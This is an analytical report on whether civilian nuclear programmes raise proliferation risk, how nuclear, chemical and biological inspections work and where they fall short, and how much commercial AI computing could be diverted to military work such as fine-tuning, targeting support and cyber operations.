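The argument is that foreign suppliers of civilian aid train a country's scientists and engineers, and may also provide a reactor, which leaves the country with nuclear knowledge and a government agency that has an interest in further nuclear work. Fuhrmann's dissertation, *The Nuclear Marketplace and Grand Strategy*, treats both as a source of momentum towards weapons. A weapons programme needs much of the same knowledge and equipment, so the aid lowers its expected cost. Leaders who would have refused to start from nothing may then go ahead, especially if they face a military threat, and the earlier aid also makes them more likely to succeed.

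*Spreading Temptation* (Fuhrmann, 2009) tested this with data on more than 2,000 civilian nuclear cooperation agreements that pairs of countries signed between 1950 and 2000. Countries that received civilian aid were more likely both to start a weapons programme and to complete one. The link was stronger for countries under threat. It held even for aid that suppliers often consider harmless, such as training scientists or providing a research reactor. According to Miller, other researchers have found similar links for technical aid from the IAEA and for transfers of enrichment and reprocessing technology.

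States rarely start weapons programmes. Miller's data contain about 15 starts in roughly 6,200 country-years (one country observed for one year), or 0.24 per cent a year. If civilian aid doubled that risk, it would still be below half a per cent a year.

The correlation may also arise partly because governments that already want weapons have a reason to seek civilian agreements, which some suppliers may sign without knowing that motive. A simple count of agreements also gives a small training scheme the same weight as the sale of a reactor. However, when Fuhrmann separated the agreements by type in *Atomic Assistance*, countries with agreements on nuclear energy were still more likely to seek weapons.

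### Miller's comparison

Miller accepts that a nuclear power programme makes a bomb technically easier to build, but he thinks two political effects offset this. A power programme gives foreign intelligence agencies purchases, sites and scientists to watch, and usually brings inspections. A country with a power programme could also lose its fuel supply if it were caught seeking weapons. In 2017, 31 countries ran nuclear power stations, but only twelve made fuel rods for light-water reactors, the most common type of power reactor.

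Fuhrmann's argument is about the term in the expected-cost formula for the facilities and staff a state still needs, while Miller's is about the terms for the chance of being caught and the penalty.

Miller counts a state as seeking weapons once it takes an important step towards them, such as making a cabinet decision or developing technology that has no other use. He compared states with and without nuclear energy programmes in several ways. Except in the first row, a state counts as having an energy programme if it has a power reactor operating or under construction.

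| Miller's comparison | Without energy programme | With energy programme |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly chance of starting to seek weapons, counting only operating reactors | 0.25% | 0.17% |
| Yearly chance of starting to seek weapons | 0.20% | 0.51% |
| States that acquired weapons, among those that sought them | 3 of 8 | 4 of 9 |
| American estimates that understated a weapons programme's progress | 51.5% | 14.8% |
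| American estimates that overstated its progress | 15.2% | 48.1% |
| Yearly chance of American sanctions while seeking weapons | 8.9% | 29% |

The differences in the first two rows have opposite signs, and neither is statistically significant. Wealthier and more industrial countries are more likely to have power reactors and more able to build weapons, so Miller also adjusted for wealth and industry. After this adjustment, when he also counted reactors under construction, countries with energy programmes had 40 per cent higher odds of starting to seek weapons in a given year. But the estimate was uncertain enough that the true effect could have been zero. Industrial capacity, by comparison, multiplied the odds by about seven. In seven of his nine statistical models, countries with energy programmes were slightly less likely to seek weapons.

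These results do not rule out a large effect. The percentages in the second row imply only about four starts in countries with energy programmes and eleven in countries without them. A rough calculation from these counts gives a 95 per cent range of 0.8 to 8 times the risk. Miller acknowledges that his tests have limited statistical power but argues that a strong effect should still have produced large positive estimates, which mostly did not appear.

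Some supporters of nuclear power have gone further and claimed that it reduces the risk of a weapons programme. WISE International's *Pro-nuclear environmentalists in denial about power/weapons connections* objects that Miller's article does not support this claim. The objection is correct, because failing to find a clear increase in risk is different from finding a reduction.

### Help for a state that has already decided

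A civilian nuclear industry can help a state that already wants weapons, even if it did not make the state want them. Of the ten countries that had an energy programme while they sought weapons, five started building power reactors only after they had begun seeking weapons. France and South Africa were among the five, and both later acquired weapons. French officials chose a type of reactor that could make both electricity and weapons plutonium. South Africa used its power programme to justify an enrichment plant, which later produced uranium for its bombs.

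For such states, the acquisition rates in the table are more relevant, but they rest on only 17 weapons programmes. Miller classed North Korea as having no energy programme, because a foreign consortium had started building a power reactor there but stopped before the country acquired weapons. Moving this one disputed case to the other group turns a small difference in success rates into a large one, 50 per cent with an energy programme and about 29 per cent without one.

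The intelligence figures provide better evidence that nuclear power makes a weapons programme harder to hide. Miller took 60 American assessments of fifteen countries that sought weapons from Montgomery and Mount's data. His percentages imply that the assessments were correct about as often for countries with energy programmes (37 per cent) as for those without (33 per cent). The main difference was that errors about countries with energy programmes were usually overestimates. All fifteen countries were seeking weapons, so these overestimates exaggerated the progress of real programmes. A state trying to avoid attention would prefer to be underestimated.

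This evidence comes only from declassified assessments, and governments may be less willing to release those that proved wrong. When Miller counted only operating reactors, the difference in underestimates was no longer statistically significant. His result also conflicts with Bollfrass's finding that agencies were more likely to misjudge programmes that produced nuclear energy.

Assumptions about civilian cover can mislead analysts, as they did with Iraq. In 1983 the CIA found no identifiable weapons programme there and judged that Iraq's chances of a nuclear capability by the 1990s depended on buying a large foreign reactor soon. Iraq instead acquired enrichment technology, largely without outsiders noticing.

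### Sanctions as a restraint

Taiwan and South Korea give the clearest support for Miller's second mechanism. Both began nuclear power programmes in the 1970s, shortly after starting weapons programmes. When Taiwanese officials discussed American demands for limits on Taiwan's nuclear work in 1977, most said Taiwan had to accept them because it expected to get half its electricity from nuclear power and the United States controlled the fuel. South Korea faced similar threats from the United States and Canada. Both countries gave up their weapons programmes in the late 1970s.

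They also depended on the United States for military protection, which American officials threatened to withdraw as well, so the nuclear supplies alone cannot explain the outcome. Miller considers Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and Sweden easy cases for his argument, because all four were friendly with the United States.

Sanctions did little to stop the four countries that acquired weapons while they had energy programmes. The United States did not threaten France with sanctions, and it waived those on India and Pakistan when it had other priorities. South African leaders thought that sanctions would remain even if they ended their weapons programme, because the sanctions were also a response to apartheid. A power programme makes a country more vulnerable to sanctions, but foreign governments still have to be willing to impose them.

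That vulnerability may be shrinking. Russia has more than 40 per cent of the world's uranium enrichment capacity, and the United States will ban imports of Russian enriched uranium from 2028. RSIS (2026), a security studies school in Singapore, reports that countries are considering their own enrichment plants to protect against supply shocks. A country that made its own fuel would be less vulnerable to sanctions and would also have the technology to make material for a bomb.

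### What counts as civilian help

Fuhrmann and Miller can both be partly right, because Fuhrmann counted agreements covering many kinds of civilian aid, while Miller counted only power reactors. Miller left out research reactors, which countries use for training, experiments and making isotopes. He wanted to know whether building power stations adds to the risk, and many countries with research reactors never build a power station.

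This choice affects how the two studies count the same countries. Miller lists seven countries that sought weapons without a nuclear energy programme: Australia, China, Egypt, Iraq, Israel, Libya and Syria. All except China and Israel had signed nuclear power agreements, according to Fuhrmann's data, although none of the five had begun building a power reactor by 2003. In Miller's data these five count as evidence that states seek weapons without nuclear energy, but they support Fuhrmann's argument if the agreements came before the weapons work.

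Neither measure directly covers the plants that make bomb material. Bernstein and Gerami (2012), in *Proliferation Risks of Civilian Nuclear Power Programs*, do not rate power stations themselves as a high risk, because weapons material is difficult to make from reactor fuel. They see the main danger in the material, technology and expertise that a state can obtain from the wider fuel cycle.

Together, the studies suggest that trained people and fuel-cycle technology help a weapons programme more than a power station does. The evidence that a power station reduces the risk is much weaker.

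### Enrichment and reprocessing plants built in secret

Fuhrmann and Tkach (2015), in *Almost nuclear*, introduced a data set of 241 enrichment and reprocessing plants that countries began building between 1939 and 2012. Under their broad definition, a state has "nuclear latency", the ability to build nuclear weapons, if it has at least one such plant in operation. Thirty-one countries met this definition, but only ten of them went on to build nuclear weapons.

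Twenty-one of the 31 countries built at least one plant in secret. Fuhrmann and Tkach count a plant as secret if the outside world did not know about it when work began. They judge that all 21 arguably had weapons programmes, although researchers still debate how much some of them wanted a bomb. Plants with only civilian uses, such as those in the Netherlands, were generally publicly known from the start.

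Secret construction is therefore a strong warning sign. It also suggests that governments that wanted a weapons option often considered civilian cover inadequate, since they hid plants they could have called fuel factories. Some may have lacked a civilian industry large enough to make that explanation believable. Miller notes that an enrichment or reprocessing plant is hard to justify economically for a small nuclear power programme.

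Foreign help was also common. Twenty-seven of the countries received it for at least one plant, and 70 plants received it in total. This fits Fuhrmann's view that outside help matters, but these figures include deliberate help with weapons as well as civilian aid.

The true number of secret plants may be higher, because Fuhrmann and Tkach required two independent sources for each plant and searched only the 69 countries that had built a research reactor. The selection problem described earlier therefore also applies here.

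*Atomic Ambiguity*, a study of American diplomacy, found that the United States made more offers of cooperation to countries with open, laboratory-scale plants and fewer to countries that worked to keep their plants secret. This is a correlation, but it suggests that secrecy can lose a state foreign goodwill as well as cost it money.

### How often hiding has worked

In *Seeking the bomb*, Narang (2022), a political scientist at MIT, distinguishes four strategies states use to pursue nuclear weapons. A sprinter builds weapons openly and quickly, while a hider tries to finish before anyone finds out. A state in sheltered pursuit relies on a powerful partner that tolerates its programme, and a hedger develops the means to build weapons but does not build them.

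Ten states tried to build a bomb in secret and only South Africa succeeded, according to Switzer's (2024) review, also titled *Seeking The Bomb*. In MIT News' *How countries go nuclear and why some do not*, Narang attributes this to poor US intelligence coverage of the Southern Hemisphere and South Africa's skill at disguising what its enrichment plant could do. American officials suspected a weapons programme but had little firm information. South Africa announced in 1993 that it had built nuclear weapons and then dismantled them.

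Ten attempts, with one success, are too few to give a precise success rate. If each attempt had the same independent chance of success, that chance could plausibly be between 0.3 and 45 per cent. A programme can also fail for reasons other than discovery. Iraq was probably only a few years from a basic nuclear weapon when it lost the 1991 war, which the coalition did not fight mainly to stop the programme. Syria is closer to a case in which hiding failed. In 2007 Israel bombed a secret reactor that Syria was building above ground. Narang says the reactor was within weeks of completion.

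Narang's categories weaken part of Miller's case for the secret route. Miller argues that a state wanting to avoid detection would probably do better without an energy programme, and cites Israel, North Korea and Syria as examples of secret efforts. Of these, only Israel and North Korea acquired weapons, and Narang classes both as sheltered, so their success may have depended more on American or Chinese tolerance than on having no energy programme.

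States that hid their nuclear weapons programmes have failed both with and without civilian nuclear power. Of those that failed, Taiwan had a nuclear energy programme, but Iraq, Libya and Syria did not. South Africa, the only one to succeed, also had an energy programme, and American intelligence mostly underestimated its weapons programme. This case directly contradicts Miller's general pattern, although one case cannot overturn it.

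Miller also cites Scott Kemp's finding that most countries that developed gas centrifuges on their own did so undetected. Centrifuges, which enrich uranium by spinning it as a gas, need no reactor and give off few signs that outsiders can observe. But a country with working centrifuges still has to enrich enough uranium and build the weapon, so this finding is compatible with a low success rate among countries that hide their programmes.

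Shaw (2022), in *Nuclear Proliferation Is Nuclear Strategy*, points out that Narang studied only states that had considered nuclear weapons. Narang's results therefore cannot show how often civilian nuclear industries lead governments to consider such weapons.

### India and the CIRUS reactor

The Canadian-supplied research reactor CIRUS gave India a source of bomb material for its 1974 test, as the first step of Fuhrmann's argument would predict. Fuhrmann's *Spreading Temptation* includes brief case studies of India and Pakistan.

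It is less clear whether the aid made India want a bomb. India had its own reason to want one after its rival China tested a nuclear weapon in 1964. Without CIRUS, India might have built its own reactor and tested later, in which case the aid affected the timing more than the decision.

CIRUS, which produced the plutonium for India's test, was not a power reactor, and Miller deliberately excluded reactors of its type from his measure. He still counts India as having acquired weapons with an energy programme because it had started building power reactors before it sought weapons, though none was operating at that point. India's success is therefore poor evidence about the effect of power stations.

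India's civilian programme also failed to expose the plan, although Miller's first mechanism suggests it would. He describes American estimates of India's weapons programme as generally correct or too high. But the Western analysts who trusted India's promise of peaceful use before the test could observe the reactor without learning what the government intended.

India is also hard to classify as a hider. MIT News lists it as a sprinter, while Narang's book discusses it among the hedgers, possibly because India kept the option open for years before building an arsenal. If the 1974 test counted as a successful secret effort, hiders would have two successes in eleven attempts.

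The threat of sanctions was weak when India made its decision. The United States began to require safeguards on all of a buyer's nuclear facilities only in 1978, and the Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose members include most major exporters, adopted the same condition in 1992. Under that rule, a promise alone was not normally enough for a country to buy a reactor like CIRUS.

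## How inspectors check nuclear, chemical and biological facilities

An inspector at a declared site starts with the state's account of it. The operator reports how much plutonium came in, how much went out and what equipment is in each room, and the inspector checks these reports against the plant. Someone searching for an undeclared site has no such account to check. If they find nothing, the country may have no such site, or they may have looked in the wrong place.

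At declared nuclear sites, the IAEA measures material, checks buildings against their plans, and relies on seals and cameras between visits. To find undeclared sites, it studies satellite images, trade data and open publications. It also depends on governments to share what their spies and satellites have found (Baker, 2023, *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*). Inspectors can investigate a suspect site only after one of these sources has given them a location.

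### Counting nuclear material

The oldest safeguards tool is material accountancy. Like UNSCOM's balance of Iraq's growth media, it compares what came in with what remains, but for one area of a plant over one period:

material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

At a power reactor, inspectors can count the fuel assemblies, and the count should match the records exactly. In a plant that separates plutonium from used fuel, the plutonium flows through pipes and tanks as a liquid, and some of it sticks to the equipment. Every measurement has an error, so the plant's accounts show small apparent gains and losses even when nothing has been diverted. The IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025) states that the agency routinely evaluates these material balances at every plant of this kind that holds or processes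 more than one significant quantity.

Consider a plant that handles 8,000 kilograms of plutonium a year, roughly the design capacity of Japan's Rokkasho reprocessing plant. If the yearly balance has a measurement uncertainty of 1 per cent, its standard error (the typical size of the error) is

0.01 × 8,000 = 80 kg

This equals ten significant quantities. Inspectors have to decide how large a shortfall should raise an alarm. If they accept a false alarm in 5 per cent of honest years, and the errors follow a normal distribution, the alarm level is 1.645 standard errors, or about 132 kilograms. For a 95 per cent chance of detection, the true loss must exceed that level by another 1.645 standard errors:

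(1.645 + 1.645) × 80 ≈ 263 kg

With yearly accounts alone, inspectors could therefore reliably detect only losses of about 33 significant quantities or more. A loss of one significant quantity, 8 kilograms, would trigger an alarm about 6 per cent of the time, hardly more often than if nothing were missing. Inspectors could lower the alarm level to 8 kilograms and catch such a loss half the time, but they would then get false alarms in 46 per cent of years with no loss.

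Closing the accounts every month helps inspectors detect a sudden theft. The plant handles about 667 kilograms a month, so an error of 1 per cent is 6.7 kilograms. Testing twelve times a year creates more chances of a false alarm, so inspectors must set the monthly alarm level higher, at about 17.5 kilograms, to keep the yearly false-alarm rate at 5 per cent. They would then have a 95 per cent chance of detecting a loss of about 28.5 kilograms within one month. This is more than three significant quantities, but far less than the 263 kilograms for annual accounts.

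A state could instead take 3 kilograms of plutonium a month, or 36 a year. Inspectors can look for a slow loss by adding up the monthly results, but how well this works depends on whether the measurement errors are independent from month to month. If they are, they partly cancel, the standard error for the year is about 23 kilograms, and the inspectors have a 47 per cent chance of noticing the missing 36. If the same badly calibrated instrument causes the error every month, the errors add up to 80 kilograms again, and the chance falls to 12 per cent. Frequent accounts therefore need good calibration. They can also interrupt production, unless the operator can estimate the plutonium in the pipes without stopping the plant to clean them out.

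Better laboratories reduce measurement errors. The IAEA jointly runs a laboratory at Rokkasho to analyse samples taken there, which avoids shipping them abroad. But at a plant of this size, even a balance accurate to 0.1 per cent would have a standard error of 8 kilograms, which is one significant quantity.

### Seals, cameras and design checks

Someone who steals plutonium also has to move it, and inspectors can watch for the movement without measuring anything precisely. Suppose that cameras and radiation sensors at the exits have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the removal of 8 kilograms. If they fail independently of the accounts, the combined chance of detection is

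1 − (0.94 × 0.2) ≈ 81%

The cameras and sensors provide almost all of this protection, but the accounts can reveal a loss through a route that nobody was watching.

A seal shows whether anyone has opened a container or a piece of equipment since the last visit. If it is intact, inspectors do not have to measure the contents again. In 2023 the IAEA verified about 26,000 seals and maintained 1,376 surveillance cameras. Inspectors can check newer seals on the spot instead of sending them back to headquarters. Laser curtains at five storage sites can detect anyone entering an area of sealed casks.

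The agency reported that its surveillance and measuring systems were working more than 99.9 per cent of the time in the year to June 2025. This figure does not measure how likely they are to detect a theft, because a working camera may point the wrong way or record a movement that looks routine. Inspectors also have to review the pictures. The agency has approved image-recognition software for this at seven Canadian facilities, where it saves inspectors considerable time.

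Cameras at a reactor cannot reveal a pipe that leads behind a wall, so inspectors carry out design checks. NTI explains that they compare the plans a state has submitted with what they see. These checks work best before builders close up the walls. IAEA staff have already been visiting a plutonium fuel factory in Japan, where the main building is not expected to be finished until 2028. Inspectors repeat the checks later because an operator could alter a plant after it opens.

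### Iraq and the Additional Protocol

Before 1991, IAEA inspectors regularly visited Tuwaitha, Iraq's main nuclear research centre, to check the declared reactor fuel, while Iraqi scientists worked on undeclared uranium enrichment in other buildings there. The safeguards agreement covered all of Iraq's nuclear material, but in practice the inspectors checked only what Iraq had declared, so they could have done every planned count correctly and still missed the weapons programme.

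According to Baker, this near-success persuaded governments to greatly strengthen inspections. The IAEA could make some changes under its existing powers, but others needed new legal authority. In 1997 its board approved the Model Additional Protocol. Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *The obligation to have Safeguards Agreements and Additional Protocols with the IAEA* says the protocol extends the agency's access to information and sites, including undeclared locations.

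A state with a protocol must report on activities that involve no nuclear material, such as making centrifuge parts or researching enrichment. Material accountancy cannot cover these activities because there is no material to count. The protocol also gives inspectors "complementary access" to more places, usually at 24 hours' notice, to check for undeclared work or resolve a contradiction in a state's reports. Inspectors used it 183 times in 2018, according to World Nuclear News' *IAEA reports on verification activities in 2018*, or in about 6 per cent of that year's 3,011 field verifications.

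Under the Additional Protocol, inspectors need a specific purpose for a visit, and the state can protect sensitive information while they are there. States also choose whether to accept a protocol, and as of June 2025, 47 states with safeguards agreements did not have one in force. Iran stopped applying its protocol in February 2021.

Even with a protocol, the IAEA often needs years to conclude that a country has no undeclared material. The EU (2026) told the agency's board in June that the IAEA was still evaluating 63 states with protocols.

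To decide where to look, IAEA analysts map the routes by which each state could obtain material for a bomb. A route may combine declared and undeclared steps, for example if a state takes low-enriched uranium from a declared fuel factory and enriches it further in a secret plant. In that case, inspectors watch the factory directly, while analysts look for signs of the secret plant in satellite images and trade data. With help from national experts, the agency has defined a model secret plant with standard processing times, which it uses to estimate how long each route would take. It gives more attention to routes of two years or less, particularly if they involve plutonium or highly enriched uranium.

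By mid-2025 the agency had applied this revised method to 45 states. For almost all of them, the expected number of visits stayed the same or fell. The method moves inspection effort towards the more dangerous routes but adds little to the total.

Baker found no known major failure of the system that combines comprehensive agreements with Additional Protocols. The older system, designed around declared facilities, repeatedly missed undeclared ones. This comparison favours the protocol but rests on only a few known attempts to cheat.

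### What particles reveal

Environmental sampling is the main technical link between the two tasks. Inspectors wipe surfaces with cloths and send the dust to a laboratory, where mass spectrometers sort atoms by weight. This can show how enriched a uranium particle is, even one smaller than a speck of dust. Georgia Tech notes that the analysis takes days or weeks. If a plant has declared enrichment to 5 per cent and a swipe contains particles at 60 per cent, the operator has to explain the discrepancy. Laboratories are also developing ways to estimate a particle's age, which could show whether it predates a state's declared work.

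Particles are hard to clean away completely, so a sample can reveal work that stopped years earlier. In 1992 North Korea told the IAEA that it had separated a small amount of plutonium once, in 1990. The agency's analysis of samples indicated that North Korea had done so several times. The samples showed that the declaration was wrong, but not how much plutonium it left out. In 1993 the agency asked to inspect two suspected waste sites, and North Korea refused.

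Inspectors need a location before they can take samples, and Iran shows how outside leads can help provide one. In 2018 Israel publicly named a warehouse at Turquzabad, near Tehran, as a secret nuclear store. The IAEA (2024) reports that its inspectors used complementary access there in 2019, and at two other undeclared locations, Varamin and "Marivan", in 2020. They found uranium particles produced by human activity at all three.

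Even when sampling identifies a particle extremely precisely, it can leave doubt about who made it, because the particle may have come from somewhere else. When inspectors found highly enriched uranium on Iranian centrifuge equipment in 2003, Iran said that the parts had been contaminated before it bought them abroad. The IAEA later found that the evidence largely supported this explanation.

### Chemical plants and trade secrets

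Chemical inspectors face a far larger and more varied industry than nuclear inspectors do. The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, bans chemical weapons but lets countries use toxic chemicals for peaceful purposes. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) checks compliance, partly by using three lists of chemicals called schedules.

Schedule 1 covers chemicals with very few uses outside weapons, such as the nerve agents sarin and VX. A state may keep no more than one tonne of them in total, for purposes such as medical research and testing protective equipment. Schedule 2 chemicals have some commercial uses. Thiodiglycol, for example, is used in some inks but can be turned into mustard gas. Schedule 3 contains chemicals that industry uses in large quantities, including phosgene, a First World War weapon that companies now use to make plastics. States must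 also declare many plants that make unlisted organic chemicals, since some have equipment that could be switched to making weapons.

On a routine visit to a chemical plant, inspectors check whether the plant matches its declaration and look for signs of undeclared Schedule 1 chemicals. They do not try to account for every kilogram the industry handles, as nuclear inspectors try to do with plutonium. Small differences in the records are therefore unlikely to reveal a diversion, so inspectors depend more on whether equipment, waste and safety precautions suit the declared product. For example, they would have reason to ask about an unexplained high-grade ventilation system at a fertiliser plant.

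Companies worry that inspectors will learn their recipes. The Chemical Weapons Convention therefore allows managed access, which lets the host limit what inspectors see while still giving them a way to check compliance. The host can remove confidential papers, cover equipment, log off computers and restrict sample analysis to chemicals relevant to the convention. OPCW inspectors can run their analytical instruments in a "blinded" mode that compares a sample with a library of those chemicals and hides everything else. This shows whether the sample contains a listed nerve agent without revealing the company's recipe.

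In Coe and Vaynman's terms, managed access lets a state safely allow more monitoring, but it can also weaken the search. If one of a building's 50 similar rooms hides weapons work and the host lets inspectors choose ten at random, they have only a 20 per cent chance of entering the right one. When a host blocks access to something, the convention requires it to make every reasonable effort to show by other means that what it is hiding is legitimate, but inspectors have to judge whether the alternative is good enough.

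Blinded analysis could miss a weapon based on a chemical that is not in the library. States added the Novichok nerve agents to Schedule 1 only after one was used in an attack in Salisbury, England, in 2018.

### Challenge inspections

A member state that suspects illegal work can ask the OPCW for a challenge inspection of any site, declared or not, on another member's territory. The accused state has no right to refuse. The OPCW's Executive Council can stop the inspection only if three-quarters of its members vote against it within 12 hours. The host may use managed access, and it has up to 108 hours after the team reaches the country to let inspectors inside the suspected site. Those four and a half days may be enough to move documents and some equipment, but are much less likely to be enough to remove every chemical trace from a production plant.

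The right to request a challenge inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention is, on paper, the strongest right of search in any of the three treaties. But no challenge inspection is known to have taken place since the convention entered into force. A government that requests one may have to reveal how it learned of the site. It also risks embarrassment if the inspectors find nothing, and a similar request in return. The possibility of an inspection may still deter some states, but less so if they come to believe that no government will request one.

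The OPCW's staff cannot fill this gap. Its director-general reminded members in October 2025 that the secretariat cannot start an investigation itself, even when there are credible allegations of chemical weapons use, and that member states must act (OPCW, 2025).

Inspections can miss undeclared items for years, as they did in Syria. The country joined the convention in 2013 and declared a chemical arsenal, which international teams removed and destroyed, but inspectors continued to find gaps in the declaration. After Bashar al-Assad's government fell in December 2024, some of its former chemical weapons experts told the new authorities and the OPCW about undeclared items at a further location, which inspectors had not learned about in more than ten years of questions. OPCW (2026) reports that some of these items might count as chemical weapons that Syria should have declared. Inspectors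 had to postpone their visit in 2025 because the site was unsafe, and reached it only after the Syrian authorities sent the necessary security information in January 2026.

### Why biological weapons have no inspectorate

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans biological weapons but does not provide for inspections, partly because many governments thought the weapons had little military value and partly because the Soviet Union opposed intrusive inspections. A state that suspects a violation can complain to the UN Security Council, where each of the five permanent members has a veto.

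Biological facilities would have been difficult to inspect even with more political support. Inspectors can account for plutonium, within limits, because it does not multiply. A small vial of bacteria can grow into a large stock within days, so no amount of missing bacteria could serve as a significant quantity. Staff can also destroy the stock with heat or disinfectant before inspectors arrive. Vaccine work and weapons work can look alike, as they did at Al Dawrah.

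From 1995 to 2001, a group of member states negotiated a protocol to add verification to the Biological Weapons Convention. The draft would have required states to declare their most relevant laboratories and factories, and created an organisation to visit some of them, chosen at random. The organisation could also have investigated suspected violations at a site or suspicious outbreaks of disease. In July 2001 the United States rejected the draft and said that further changes could not fix it. American officials argued that it would fail to catch cheats and would expose the secrets of biodefence programmes and drug companies.

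These two complaints match the two sides of Coe and Vaynman's trade-off. More access might have answered the first but would have worsened the second. Supporters of the protocol, including the European Union, thought declarations and visits would make cheating riskier and give states a way to ask questions about a suspicious site, though they did not expect to catch every violation. Their case was reasonable, because a state with a secret programme must keep its cover story consistent over many years. But the inspectors who exposed Al Hakam needed about four years to do so, even with far wider powers than the 2001 protocol would have provided.

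States took up verification of the Biological Weapons Convention again in December 2022, when they created a working group to consider it among other measures. The group was to finish by the end of 2025 if possible, and no later than the convention's next review conference, due by 2027. In September 2025 President Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States would lead an effort to enforce the convention with an AI verification system. Such a system might find patterns in declarations or trade data faster than people can, but states would still have to agree to supply the data and allow investigations of anything suspicious it found. As of 2026 the convention still has no inspectorate, and any single government can block the creation of one because the working group decides by consensus.

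Until that changes, states exchange annual reports about laboratories and disease outbreaks. Many do not submit them, and no international body checks their accuracy.

### Reach, intrusion and cost

The three regimes differ most in how far inspectors can go without another government's help.

| | Nuclear | Chemical | Biological |
|---|---|---|---|
| What routine checks can detect | Missing declared material and misuse of declared plants | Banned production at declared industrial sites | Nothing, as there are no routine checks |
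| Access to undeclared sites | Complementary access, where a state has a protocol | Challenge inspection, if another state requests one | None without the state's consent or Security Council action |
| Intrusion at ordinary sites | Repeated visits, with cameras and seals in place all year at many plants | Occasional visits with managed access | Written reports only |
| Official verification budget for 2026 | €171.4 million | €33.2 million | No inspection budget |
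| Inspections | More than 3,150 field verifications in 2024 | 210 industry inspections approved for 2026 | None |

The nuclear budget, taken from the IAEA's *The Agency’s Programme and Budget 2026–2027* (2025), is about 39 per cent of the agency's regular operating budget. In 2024, the IAEA carried out verifications at more than 1,380 facilities and other locations. The chemical figures come from OPCW (2025).

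Dividing each budget by the number of inspections gives about €54,000 per nuclear verification and €158,000 per chemical inspection. These averages are a poor guide to the price of a visit because the budgets also pay for laboratories, equipment and analysis, the nuclear count comes from an earlier year, and the chemical budget covers work besides industry inspections. But they suggest that frequent nuclear visits are affordable because the number of sites is limited. If the OPCW had 4,000 industrial sites to visit, 210 inspections a year would reach each one about once every 19 years. Inspectors can concentrate on the riskiest sites, but this leaves even longer gaps at the others.

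The number of chemical inspections has not fully recovered from the COVID-19 pandemic. In *Biennial Programme and Budget of the OPCW for 2026 and 2027* (2025), India urges the organisation to return in 2027 to its established practice of 241 inspections a year. Members have approved that number, but in November 2025 they also called on 32 states to pay overdue contributions.

Nuclear inspectors have a similar problem because IAEA members kept the agency's 2026 budget at its 2025 level in cash terms, although it was safeguarding a record amount of nuclear material and expected more as countries built reactors. The regular budget still pays for inspections, but in January 2026 the IAEA said it increasingly relied on voluntary contributions to improve its equipment and methods.

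## Whether commercial AI computing can be turned to military work

A chip can run a military job overnight and return to civilian work in the morning without leaving the building. Diverting plutonium, by contrast, means removing it from a plant, and the loss may appear in the plant's material accounts. How much an army gains from using civilian chips this way depends on the job, because military tasks need different amounts and kinds of computing.

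### Training and adapting models

Training a large model from scratch takes thousands of accelerators, joined by links fast enough to combine their results every few seconds. A commercial training cluster has both. The calculations are much the same whether the data are novels or satellite images, so a cluster built to train chatbots could also train a model for an army.

Adapting a finished model takes far less. A common estimate is

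training FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

where parameters are the model's internal numbers and tokens are the word fragments it learns from. Adapting a model with 70 billion parameters on one billion tokens of military documents would take about 4.2 × 10^20 FLOP. An H100 can perform about 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second, and training typically achieves around 40 per cent of that. Eight H100s, which fit in a single server, would finish the job in about a day and a half.

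The Pentagon already uses adapted commercial models. Its chief digital and AI officer, Cameron Stanley, told a court in June 2026 that the Pentagon relies on derivatives of products from Elon Musk's company xAI, according to Truthout's *Federal Judge Denies Motion by xAI to Dismiss NAACP Lawsuit Against Data Center*. One expensive training run can therefore serve both xAI's commercial customers and the armed forces.

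### Running models for intelligence and targeting

Running a model (inference) takes enough chip memory to hold it, but far fewer chips than training it did. A training cluster can do this work, although it may be too far from the users. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) notes that location matters much less for training than for inference, which responds faster when it runs near its users. Secret work also needs machines on a network that the armed forces have approved for it.

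The American armed forces use a platform called the Maven Smart System to combine data from sensors and other sources and recommend targets. Terrill (2026), in *The unlikely role of Operation Epic Fury in a Mississippi AI data center lawsuit*, reports Stanley's statement that its users process nearly two billion tokens a day on the Pentagon's top-secret network. The computing this takes is roughly

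inference FLOP ≈ 2 × parameters used per token × tokens

The sizes of the models are not public, but if they used 500 billion parameters for each token, the daily load would be about 2 × 10^21 FLOP. Inference often leaves chips waiting for memory. If H100s therefore ran at only 10 per cent of their peak speed, about 235 of them could handle the average load. The Pentagon would want several times as many for busy periods, and its other networks add to the load. But even 1,000 chips would be 1 per cent of a 100,000-chip cluster.

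### Cyber operations

Cyber operations also depend mainly on inference. A team could run many copies of a model at once, each searching a different piece of software for weaknesses. A thousand copies, each producing 50 tokens a second, would generate about 4.3 billion tokens a day and, under the same assumptions, occupy about 500 H100s. A commercial cluster suits this work well, though the team would also need ordinary processors to test its attacks.

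Breaking codes by trying every key is a much less promising use. *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) describes a Chinese military request for AI to test encryption methods, probably including MISTY1, which the Japanese government used until 2013. If 5,000 chips each tried 100 billion keys a second, they could try every key of DES, an old American standard with 56-bit keys, in under three minutes. MISTY1 has 128-bit keys, and trying half of them would take about ten million billion years. An attacker would do better to look for mistakes in the software that uses the cipher.

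### Numerical precision and weapons simulation

Nuclear weapons designers simulate, in many tiny steps, how shock waves, heat and radiation move through a device. These simulations usually need numbers with many significant digits. A 64-bit number holds about sixteen decimal digits and a 32-bit number about seven. Bfloat16, a 16-bit format common in AI training, holds only two or three.

For example, suppose a program starts with 1,000 and adds 0.1 a million times. The correct answer is 101,000. With 64-bit numbers, the result is correct to about ten digits. With 32-bit numbers, it is nearly 1 per cent too high because the rounding errors accumulate. With bfloat16, the total stays at 1,000, because the next number the format can hold is 1,004 and each addition rounds back down.

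AI training can use low-precision arithmetic because each step makes only a rough correction, and developers keep the most sensitive running totals in a more precise format. Nvidia took advantage of this in the B300, introduced in 2025, by giving more of the chip to low-precision arithmetic. As a result, the B300 can perform only about 1.3 trillion high-precision 64-bit operations a second, compared with 34 trillion for the H100, or 67 trillion when the H100 is multiplying matrices.

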